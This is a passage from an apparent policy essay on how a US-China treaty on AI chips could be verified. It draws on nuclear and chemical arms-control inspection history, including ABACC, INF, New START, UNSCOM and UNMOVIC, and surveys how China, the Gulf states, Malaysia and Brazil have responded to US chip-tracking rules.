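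Resende also shows how new fears can make an old agreement look inadequate. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998 assuming it would not have to accept more inspections than it already had, so it regarded demands for wider access as a change to the rules. An AI treaty would face this problem much sooner, because a verification method that was adequate one year might miss an important kind of training the next.

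Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine may be a harder test. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for submarine fuel, under a separate arrangement that must not give the IAEA classified knowledge of how the fuel is used. IAEA head Rafael Grossi expects ABACC's importance to grow as the project advances, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. Governments would surely want a similar exception for military AI.

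### American and Soviet inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union had far more reason to distrust each other, and far more to hide. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed all 2,692 of their missiles covered by the treaty, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

These regimes were also negotiated under pressure. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 partly to make Moscow negotiate, and Soviet diplomats walked out of the talks in response. But both sides could do without a treaty, and neither could dictate its terms.

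Early in 1987 the United States proposed reciprocal short-notice inspections at almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see at US weapons plants and intelligence facilities, and they scaled back the proposal. The United States has had no such reason for restraint over chips, because its proposed rules would not let Chinese inspectors into American facilities.

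The final treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and fewer later. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other country. American inspectors went to a Soviet plant in Votkinsk that made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

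The Americans installed an X-ray scanner at Votkinsk to examine missiles in their canisters. In March 1990, before the two sides had agreed how to use it, Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the plant over the inspectors' protests. Diplomats resolved the dispute soon afterwards. Both governments had accepted a scanner in principle, but they still had to negotiate the choice of machine, its settings and who could keep the images.

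The treaty also needed the consent of allies. Soviet inspectors visited American bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, whose governments signed agreements to let them in. A US-Chinese treaty covering American-owned data centres in Malaysia would likewise need Malaysia's consent, which would give Malaysia some influence over the procedures.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Twice a year they exchanged detailed data on their forces, including the location and identification number of every missile. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count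 them without seeing their design.

Suppose a side secretly put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles. If inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. After two years it would be about 88 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few inspections can make large-scale cheating risky if the inspected side has declared where all its missiles are.

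The system worked for nine years. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their forces. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington disputed this.

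In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Kyiv. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. Washington then stopped sharing its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

New START's verification failed because one party stopped cooperating, not because anyone doubted the instruments. Equal power made the treaty fair, but it also meant that nobody could make Russia let the inspectors back in. One partial remedy is to agree in advance on inspections that outlast the main agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) recommended this for countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, including Brazil and Argentina, which would sign a second agreement with the IAEA that took effect only if the first one ended. For chips, the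 equivalent might be a promise that the meters and servers already installed would keep reporting for several years after a withdrawal. A government could still unplug them, but everyone would see that it had.

### A network that every member can read

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first and nine of them, including the United States, China, India and Russia, are not currently parties. Its monitoring network is nonetheless operating, with about 300 stations that record shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw recordings and its own analysis to every country that has signed.

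Brazil's government receives the same recordings from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network as the US government does, and can ask its own seismologists to interpret them. The treaty's organisation in Vienna identifies and locates events, but the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

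The nuclear test-ban monitoring network has also let other countries check an American accusation. In February 2026 a senior US official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the Vienna organisation that runs the network replied that it had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test at that time. This did not clear China, because the network may miss very small explosions, but it gave other countries evidence beyond the two governments' claims. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar source of evidence if Washington accused China of hiding a data centre.

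The countries that host the stations also operate them, so a host can withhold data. In August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data soon after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. The other stations kept working, and the gap in the Russian data itself drew attention.

The test ban treaty imposes equal duties, but its drafting is disputed. India blocked the text in Geneva in 1996, partly because the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly instead. India still has not signed, so it has no right to the monitoring network's data. The network's openness has not overcome India's objection to the treaty.

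### What did the work

Negotiation among equals seems to have reassured the parties much more than anyone else. Argentina trusted ABACC because Argentines had helped write its rules and had seen the Brazilian plants. Germany and Japan had done neither, but they could rely on the IAEA, which took its own measurements. Under New START, other countries mostly got summary figures and had to trust the two governments for the rest. The test-ban network requires the least trust in the states that designed it, because any member can redo the analysis.

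Having helped write the rules probably matters most when inspectors need more access than the rules require. Argentina opened an unfinished plant to ABACC, though it could have refused. Brazil was much less forthcoming with the IAEA, even though it had signed the four-party agreement voluntarily.

Equal duties stopped either side from asking for inspections it would not tolerate at home. They also gave each government something to lose by obstructing the other's inspectors. That incentive lasted until 2023, when Russia decided it could do without American data.

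Jointly agreed equipment prevented many arguments, as the trouble at Votkinsk, which lacked it, shows. Joint design of every instrument, which some researchers propose for AI chips, is not necessary. ABACC and the IAEA mostly agreed on how to use and calibrate existing instruments.

A system that began under coercion could gain most of these features if it were handed over to joint control. China had no part in writing the original rules, but the handover could let it help rewrite them.

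### When equals do not agree

ABACC may have succeeded because the danger was already fading. Argentina and Brazil both had civilian governments, neither had a bomb, and they were planning a common market. An ABACC official, Oliveira, told the news agency IPS that the system "works well, because relations between the two countries are very good". If the inspections resulted from good relations rather than causing them, ABACC is a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China.

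The INF Treaty is a better answer to this objection, because the missiles it banned were a serious threat and the two sides were still enemies. But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated. Both also had satellites that could detect large violations. A limit on AI training might offer less protection, since a government that fears losing a decisive lead could see even one successful secret project as a disaster.

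Negotiations among equals can also fail, leaving no inspectorate to study. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets offered no more than three, and neither could make the other give way. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from a distance, and went on testing underground for decades.

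Negotiation is often slow. The INF talks took six years, with a long break after the Soviet walkout. An international group of experts began designing the test-ban monitoring network in 1976, twenty years before there was a treaty to use it. Argentina and Brazil drafted ABACC's common system in only a few months, but after a decade of nuclear contacts. New START took about a year because its negotiators could adapt procedures from an earlier treaty. Research on chip verification could also shorten talks on an AI treaty by giving negotiators procedures to adapt.

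### Are Washington and Beijing equals in AI chips?

The United States and China can each refuse a treaty. China makes its own AI chips, has its own leading AI companies, and can retaliate against American pressure by restricting rare-earth exports. The United States cannot force China to admit inspectors, just as Brazil could not force Argentina to. Malaysia is in a weaker position because it depends on Nvidia's chips.

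The United States and China are less equal in what they would give up under a treaty. American companies have more and better AI chips than Chinese companies, and easier access to the factories that make them. A treaty that froze each country's chips at present numbers would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would probably reject it. A common limit on the size of training runs would hold back American companies while Chinese companies caught up to it, so Washington would want something in return.

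Nuclear history suggests that a gap like this can prevent agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed to destroy them after an international system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop its own programme first and trust the Americans to keep their promise. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A Chinese strategist could reasonably conclude that China should build more chips before negotiating.

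Exact parity may not be necessary. The Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States under the INF Treaty because it wanted American missiles out of Europe. China might accept inspections while behind if it got access to better chips, or if it feared an uncontrolled race more than a temporary disadvantage. Washington would have to believe that its lead was too short or too dangerous to protect above all else. The two governments are now equal enough that either can block a treaty, but it is much less clear that they want the same limits.

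Even a fair bargain between them would leave India and Brazil as outsiders. Those two countries could ask for the raw data and for an international body with its own instruments, as the IAEA has in Brazil. They could also follow Brazil's 1991 example by designing inspections with a neighbour or another partner and offering to connect them to the wider system. India would then arrive at the treaty talks with procedures it had helped to write.

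## Whether a verifier can stay independent of its strongest member

India and Brazil could ask for an international body with its own instruments, but that body might still serve its most powerful member. The United States would probably supply much of the equipment and expertise for checking AI chips. It could use the inspectors' access to gather intelligence, pressure them over a finding, or force out an official it disliked, all of which have happened to arms inspectors.

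### Inspectors on loan

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had sweeping powers but no regular budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, governments lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and kept paying them. They also supplied most of its equipment and transport for the first five years.

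Borrowing had advantages. The first team was in Iraq within two months, and many countries sent their best experts. By 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported, as the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*.

But Iraq was hiding much of its weapons programme, and the inspectors needed leads that only governments could provide. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) described their success as dependent on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph.

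In January 1996 UNSCOM went further and began working with American agencies to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services that were concealing the weapons. UNSCOM took the political risk, but the United States kept the results. That September UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, gave the director of the CIA a memo, which Gellman quotes in *UNSCOM colluded with US*. Ekeus complained that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January but had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions".

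### What the United States did with the access

The operation became a scandal in January 1999. American newspapers reported that the United States had used the intercepts to study Saddam Hussein's personal security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, and that American officials had passed on the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that the same Iraqi services guarded both Saddam and his weapons, so nobody could spy on one without learning about the other. This may well have been true, but it would hardly persuade another government to let such inspectors in.

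In March the Washington Post reported a second operation. American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. As Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper said that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and that the intercepts had nothing to do with its work. A White House spokesman acknowledged gathering intelligence but maintained that all of it was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

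The evidence for the first operation is stronger, because Washington confirmed it. The report of hidden antennas relied on unnamed officials, as did the claim that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, was convinced UNSCOM had helped the Americans spy. His spokesman rejected that account of his views the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). The United States may not have been the only offender, since Vest and Madsen (1999) report that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

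These reports, like the complaints about SWIFT, alleged that a powerful state had used genuine information for another purpose, and none accused UNSCOM of inventing a finding. Information gathered under a treaty on AI chips could be misused in the same way, for example if an air force chose targets from the inspectors' list of data centres. A timing server that American technicians installed inside a Chinese data centre could also contain a hidden antenna.

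Iraq had stopped cooperating by the end of October 1998, before most details of the spying came out, so the spying did not cause the breakdown of inspections. But it gave Iraq a good excuse for keeping the inspectors out, and UNSCOM never went back.

### A cipher company in a neutral country

Buying equipment from a neutral country may not protect the buyer against hidden antennas. Some 120 countries, including India, Pakistan and Iran, bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG, according to Daily Sabah (2020), without knowing that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned it. The two agencies made their agreement in 1970, DW reports, and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) notes that people had long suspected the company, but the documents that proved them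 right became public only in 2020.

Swiss institutions did not protect Crypto AG's customers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarises a parliamentary inquiry, which found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the company's secret owners since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages and failed to inform the responsible minister. Swissinfo quotes one scholar who considers the affair a clear violation of the law of neutrality and another who thinks the question matters only if the Swiss authorities knew.

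The legal question matters less to a buyer in New Delhi than the fact that the officials best placed to expose the deception were benefiting from it. The same could be true in any neutral country that hosted a chip verification system. A Swiss or Singaporean company might run the landmark servers honestly, but the treaty's parties would need to know who owned the company and be able to examine its equipment themselves.

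A chip's location replies are less sensitive than an embassy's telegrams, because they are meant to tell someone else where the chip is. The greater danger is that a supplier would secretly copy the signing keys and forge replies.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

A state that cannot influence the instruments may still be able to remove the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave him a second term, running until May 2005.

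The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes Bustani's dismissal. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked him to resign, citing poor financial management, a lack of transparency and low staff morale. When he refused, the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's executive council in March. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special conference of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

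Bustani has said that Washington's real aim was to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention. Membership would have sent OPCW inspectors to Iraq while the United States was preparing for war. He also told the tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations, that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

The tribunal ruled for him in July 2003 without deciding whether either allegation was true. It found that the conference had given extremely vague reasons and had not let him defend himself before an independent body. It said that if member states could dismiss an agency's head at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and by then a successor had been running the agency for about a year.

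The OPCW had argued that the dismissal was a political decision, which a tribunal for staff disputes could not review. This argument has some merit. The legal commentary *Casenote* observes that the head of an agency is more than an employee. Governments also need some way to remove a chief inspector they no longer trust with their secrets. But a ruling that arrives more than a year later does little to protect the inspections. The voting rule might have protected them better if it had required two-thirds of all 98 states taking part, because the motion would then have needed 66 votes and failed.

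### Inspectors who contradicted Washington

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). A plan published by the United Nations (2000) made most of UNMOVIC's staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could still lend experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with the express approval of UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix.

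UNMOVIC could receive national intelligence only through Blix or a single office, whose head had to assess it critically. The flow "must be one-way only", though UNMOVIC could ask an agency to clarify what it had sent. Even such a question can reveal which site interests the inspectors.

UNMOVIC also had a share of Iraq's oil revenue and bought most of its own equipment. By February 2003 it had 202 staff in Iraq from 60 countries, according to the United Nations (2003). Some of the pressure on it came from countries other than the United States. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that Blix was resisting some Security Council members who wanted to keep experienced arms control specialists off his staff to placate Iraq.

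UNMOVIC and the IAEA began inspections in Iraq in November 2002, as the United States prepared to invade. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents several governments had given the agency about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how IAEA staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government, and confirmed their conclusion with outside experts.

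ElBaradei also disputed the American claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Inspectors had collected designs, purchase records and minutes of Iraqi committee meetings, and worked out why the specifications had changed over the years. They concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. President Bush had made the enrichment claim in two major speeches, as Warrick (2003) notes in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*.

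Blix told the same meeting that his inspectors had found no evidence for intelligence agencies' claims about mobile biological weapons plants. They had also looked for underground factories, using radar in some places, and found none.

The inspectors were largely right. After the invasion, an American-led search team had relatively free access to Iraq for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC, but did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions, according to Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*. The episode is the best evidence that an international verifier can contradict its strongest member on a subject that matters greatly to that member. The inspectors' findings did not stop the war, which began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

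The inspectors could contradict Washington because they had other evidence, but they also accepted national intelligence. About a dozen countries had supplied information to UNMOVIC, and ElBaradei asked governments for more in the same statement in which he rejected the Niger documents. Treaty inspectors could handle American tips about chips in the same way. If the Commerce Department reported that 5,000 processors had disappeared from a site in Malaysia, the inspectors could visit and count the processors there before accusing anyone.

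### Safeguards for chip location records

Some of UNMOVIC's reforms would probably have done more than others to prevent the abuses under UNSCOM. Putting inspectors on UN contracts makes it harder for a government to give them orders, but it would not have exposed the antennas that outside technicians hid in borrowed equipment. The people who handle chip location records should work for the treaty body and come from many countries. Engineers on loan from Nvidia could explain how the software works without access to the records. Two engineers from rival countries could also install each server together, on the model of ABACC's cross-inspections.

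Independent funding matters, but less than one might expect. UNSCOM began to receive Iraqi oil money after 1996, but the eavesdropping continued. The IAEA contradicted the United States in 2003 although it depended on American contributions for about a quarter of its regular budget. Secure funding helps mainly by letting a verifier buy and test its own equipment, which a chip treaty body could afford, at least for landmark servers. If members paid in advance, threats to withhold contributions would also be weaker.

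Deciding who should see the raw data is harder. Under UNSCOM, American agencies processed the intercepts and decided which parts the inspectors got. The Commerce Secretary would be in a similar position if a treaty relied on the record that the Chip Security Act allows. The treaty body should therefore receive the chips' signed replies directly and do its own analysis.

Giving every member the complete record would make that analysis easy to check, but it would also show them where the others' data centres are. As a compromise, each state could publish a digital fingerprint of its chip list, which would commit it to the list without revealing the contents, and then reveal particular entries when inspectors asked. In a dispute, the accused state would see all the evidence against it, and other members would see the data on the chips in question. The body's staff would still learn the location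 of many data centres over time, so the treaty would also need penalties for leaks.

Under a one-way rule for intelligence, the Commerce Department could send tips to the treaty body but would receive only the findings that all members received. The rule would mainly protect what China declared about its own chips and data centres. It would do little to hide the locations of exported Nvidia chips, which the department might already know. American officials might share less if they got nothing extra in return, though they would also want the body to act on their tips.

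The head of a chip verification body would probably decide when a failed location check became a formal accusation, so governments would have strong reasons to pressure that person. A single long term would remove the need to seek re-election. The treaty could allow dismissal only for specific misconduct, after a hearing before independent judges and a vote by two-thirds of all members. Under these rules, members might have to keep an incompetent head for years if that person had done nothing seriously wrong.

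### Whether the origin of a verifier matters

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both inspected Iraq with nearly the same powers, and Iraq accepted both under pressure. They differed mainly in staffing, equipment and how they handled intelligence, and only UNSCOM is known to have let a member state use its access for spying. This suggests that safeguards can protect a verifier's independence even if it was set up through coercion.

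The comparison is far from perfect. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for 111 days, whereas UNSCOM was there for more than seven years. The eavesdropping through UNSCOM stayed largely secret for more than two years, so 111 days may have been too short for anyone to spy through UNMOVIC, or for others to find out. American agencies also knew that journalists and Iraqi officials would be watching for a repeat.

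The Chemical Weapons Convention was freely negotiated, and its members, including the United States, joined voluntarily and accepted the same basic duties. The United States still managed to remove Bustani. The IAEA's statute was also negotiated, but its inspectors successfully defied Washington the following year. In these cases, the outcome depended more on the agency's rules and its access to evidence than on how the agency began.

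UNMOVIC's own history says that it is always better to create an inspection system through cooperation than under threat of military action. Its reasons are mostly practical, since inspectors need help from the state they are inspecting. It adds that either kind of system needs military, economic and political pressure behind it.

If a verifier originates in coercion, the stronger state could still capture it more easily, because the verifier might inherit that state's people and equipment. A treaty body that took over the American chip system, for example, would start with American software and staff. UNMOVIC had almost three years to recruit and train inspectors, but only because Iraq would not let it in, and Iraq resumed work on banned missiles during that time. Members of a chip treaty could avoid such a gap by replacing the American parts of the system after signing the agreement but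 before it enters into force.

Allies that had adopted chip rules to avoid American penalties might hesitate to defend a chief inspector Washington wanted to remove. But the 43 governments that abstained in Bustani's case had joined the convention freely. If a treaty required two-thirds of all members to approve a dismissal, governments afraid to oppose the United States openly could still protect the inspector by abstaining.

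## How China and other third states have responded to US chip rules

China objected to American chip tracking before any country had required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, as the Chip Security Act had proposed that May. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

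Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer published a longer denial, which also said the chips had no kill switches and argued against American proposals to require them. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, and Nvidia could hardly prove that a chip had no back door while keeping the design secret. Sixteen months later, Nvidia made location checks a condition for foreign cloud companies, using software that those companies would knowingly install. This was consistent with the denial, though it probably did not reassure Beijing.

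Over the following months, Chinese officials restricted Nvidia's chips mostly through private instructions, which the press reported. In August 2025 they discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia processor made for China. Customs officers stepped up checks on Nvidia shipments at major ports in October, and in November officials told new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips.

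### The H200 in 2026

The United States then offered China a much better chip, the H200. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, and officials began to judge license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. It also required buyers to screen their own customers so that nobody without permission could use the chips remotely.

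The main obstacle was now Beijing, which kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips for months. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that in July Beijing planned to let a few of them, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. Each company would have to explain why it needed the Nvidia chip rather than a Chinese one. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The following week, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

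By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the United States had cleared them to buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers grow. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said it was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

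### Back doors, industrial policy or bargaining

Fear of back doors explains some of China's response. Its August 2025 guidance was strictest for government work, where a hidden control would do the most harm. Officials might also worry about tampering because the H200s, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

But this fear does not explain why Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent, which hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese people, install 10,000 of the chips each. A back door would be just as dangerous if the buyer had shown that no Chinese product met its needs. It would not be much safer in Hong Kong either, since it could leak a company's AI model from there as easily as from Shenzhen.

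Industrial policy fits the purchasing decisions better. Officials asked buyers about Chinese alternatives and loosened the restrictions when Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. Analysts told Feng that the July approvals would ease a temporary shortage of training chips and give domestic producers more time. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, also conclude that Beijing discouraged purchases to push demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than anything Chinese labs could buy at home. They argue against export controls, but their explanation agrees with the reports from China.

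The evidence that Beijing was bargaining is mostly the timing of its actions. The H20 summons came about two weeks after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip, and two days after American and Chinese negotiators finished a round of trade talks in Stockholm. That September, while the two sides were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. Beijing may well have used Nvidia to gain leverage in the talks. However, it kept restricting the H200 for months after relations had improved and Washington had approved the sales, which would be odd if the restrictions were mainly meant as leverage.

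Beijing's purchasing decisions seem to reflect mostly industrial policy, along with a real but narrower security concern. The difference matters for a treaty because better verification could address only the security concern. If Chinese engineers could inspect every part of an H200, Beijing might trust the chip in a ministry but would still want Alibaba to buy from Huawei. However, a government's refusal to buy a chip for industrial reasons doesn't mean it has also refused inspections of its data centres.

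### What China proposes instead

China's official proposals focus on who makes the rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and it supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. In July 2025, five days before the H20 summons, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

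These proposals would give Brazil or Malaysia a formal say that the Chip Security Act denies them. But they focus much more on development and access than on limits on AI, and they contain little about verification. The 2023 initiative calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but it does not explain how one government would check another. Other governments would also have to consider whether they could trust a body based in Shanghai, just as a Chinese official might question whether to trust a server in Virginia.

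China again objected to the latest US rule on grounds of order and sovereignty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and restricted the computing power that data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain. The ministry's quoted statement did not mention back doors or inaccurate checks.

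In *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University in Shanghai examine a draft American rule that would have sorted buyers by how much computing power they wanted. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March. Yao and Li warn that if such a rule required location checks, the US government could trace the chips of even a small research institute in Europe or Asia.

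They objected most to what they call one-way transparency. As they read the draft, larger buyers would have had to disclose their customers, business plans and perhaps even the structure of their AI models to American officials, who might also claim a right to inspect the data centres. A data centre in Europe could then become something like a US "enclave". They also argued that knowing where a chip is does not prevent a Chinese company from using it over the internet, a technical point that American supporters of tracking would accept.

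Yao and Li do not say what kind of chip verification China should accept. Their objection to one-way transparency might not apply if both sides were transparent, but that is an inference. No Chinese official appears to have publicly set out terms either, which is unsurprising because doing so before talks began would weaken China's negotiating position.

Scientists have come closest to setting terms for hardware checks. In September 2024, after a meeting in Venice, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao said in a statement that states might eventually verify one another's claims about AI through independent audits, software records and mechanisms in AI chips. The signatories wanted scientists from different countries to develop and stress-test these methods together to make them trustworthy worldwide. This is close to the joint design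 that Aarne and Petrie describe. The statement does not bind the Chinese government, but it shows that at least some prominent Chinese scientists do not reject hardware checks in principle.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to American conditions because they wanted many chips. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

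That November, the US Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department did not publish the details when it announced the exports. Yao and Li add that the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. They see the arrangement as a model that the withdrawn draft would have extended to any project with more than 200,000 top-end chips.

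The UAE made large concessions to get American chips, but it had alternatives. It is rich, and China would gladly have sold it more equipment. It also did not rely entirely on American technology, since Graylin and Rosenwasser note that its K2-Think model builds on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Gulf governments evidently think that American chips are worth the conditions, but they have not had to decide whether they would believe an American report about another country's chips.

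### Malaysia, Brazil and India

Malaysia has accepted most of the American rules while asking for evidence behind the accusations. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. After the November 2026 rule, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and that the rule would give investors clear direction. The government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it knew the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

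But Johari also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that companies renting space in its data centres had re-exported chips illegally. Before acting, he wanted to know who had done it and to see the shipping documents. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. A deputy minister promised a review of chip shipments, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysia was already investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Johari was talking about export enforcement, but a state accused of breaking an AI treaty would also want to see the evidence.

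On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips US companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He said it would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He did not expect a problem, he said, because "we have no other choice" if the country wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Five days later, he told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the new restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)).

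Anwar's remark is unusually candid evidence about what a buyer's consent is worth. It is almost exactly what Gruber's theory would predict.

Brazil has been more cautious in public. Vargas (2026), in *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil*, noted that the American rule still had no confirmed effective date the day after its release. President Lula's government was assessing the likely effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The government does not seem to have taken a public position on location checks or on the rule's fairness.

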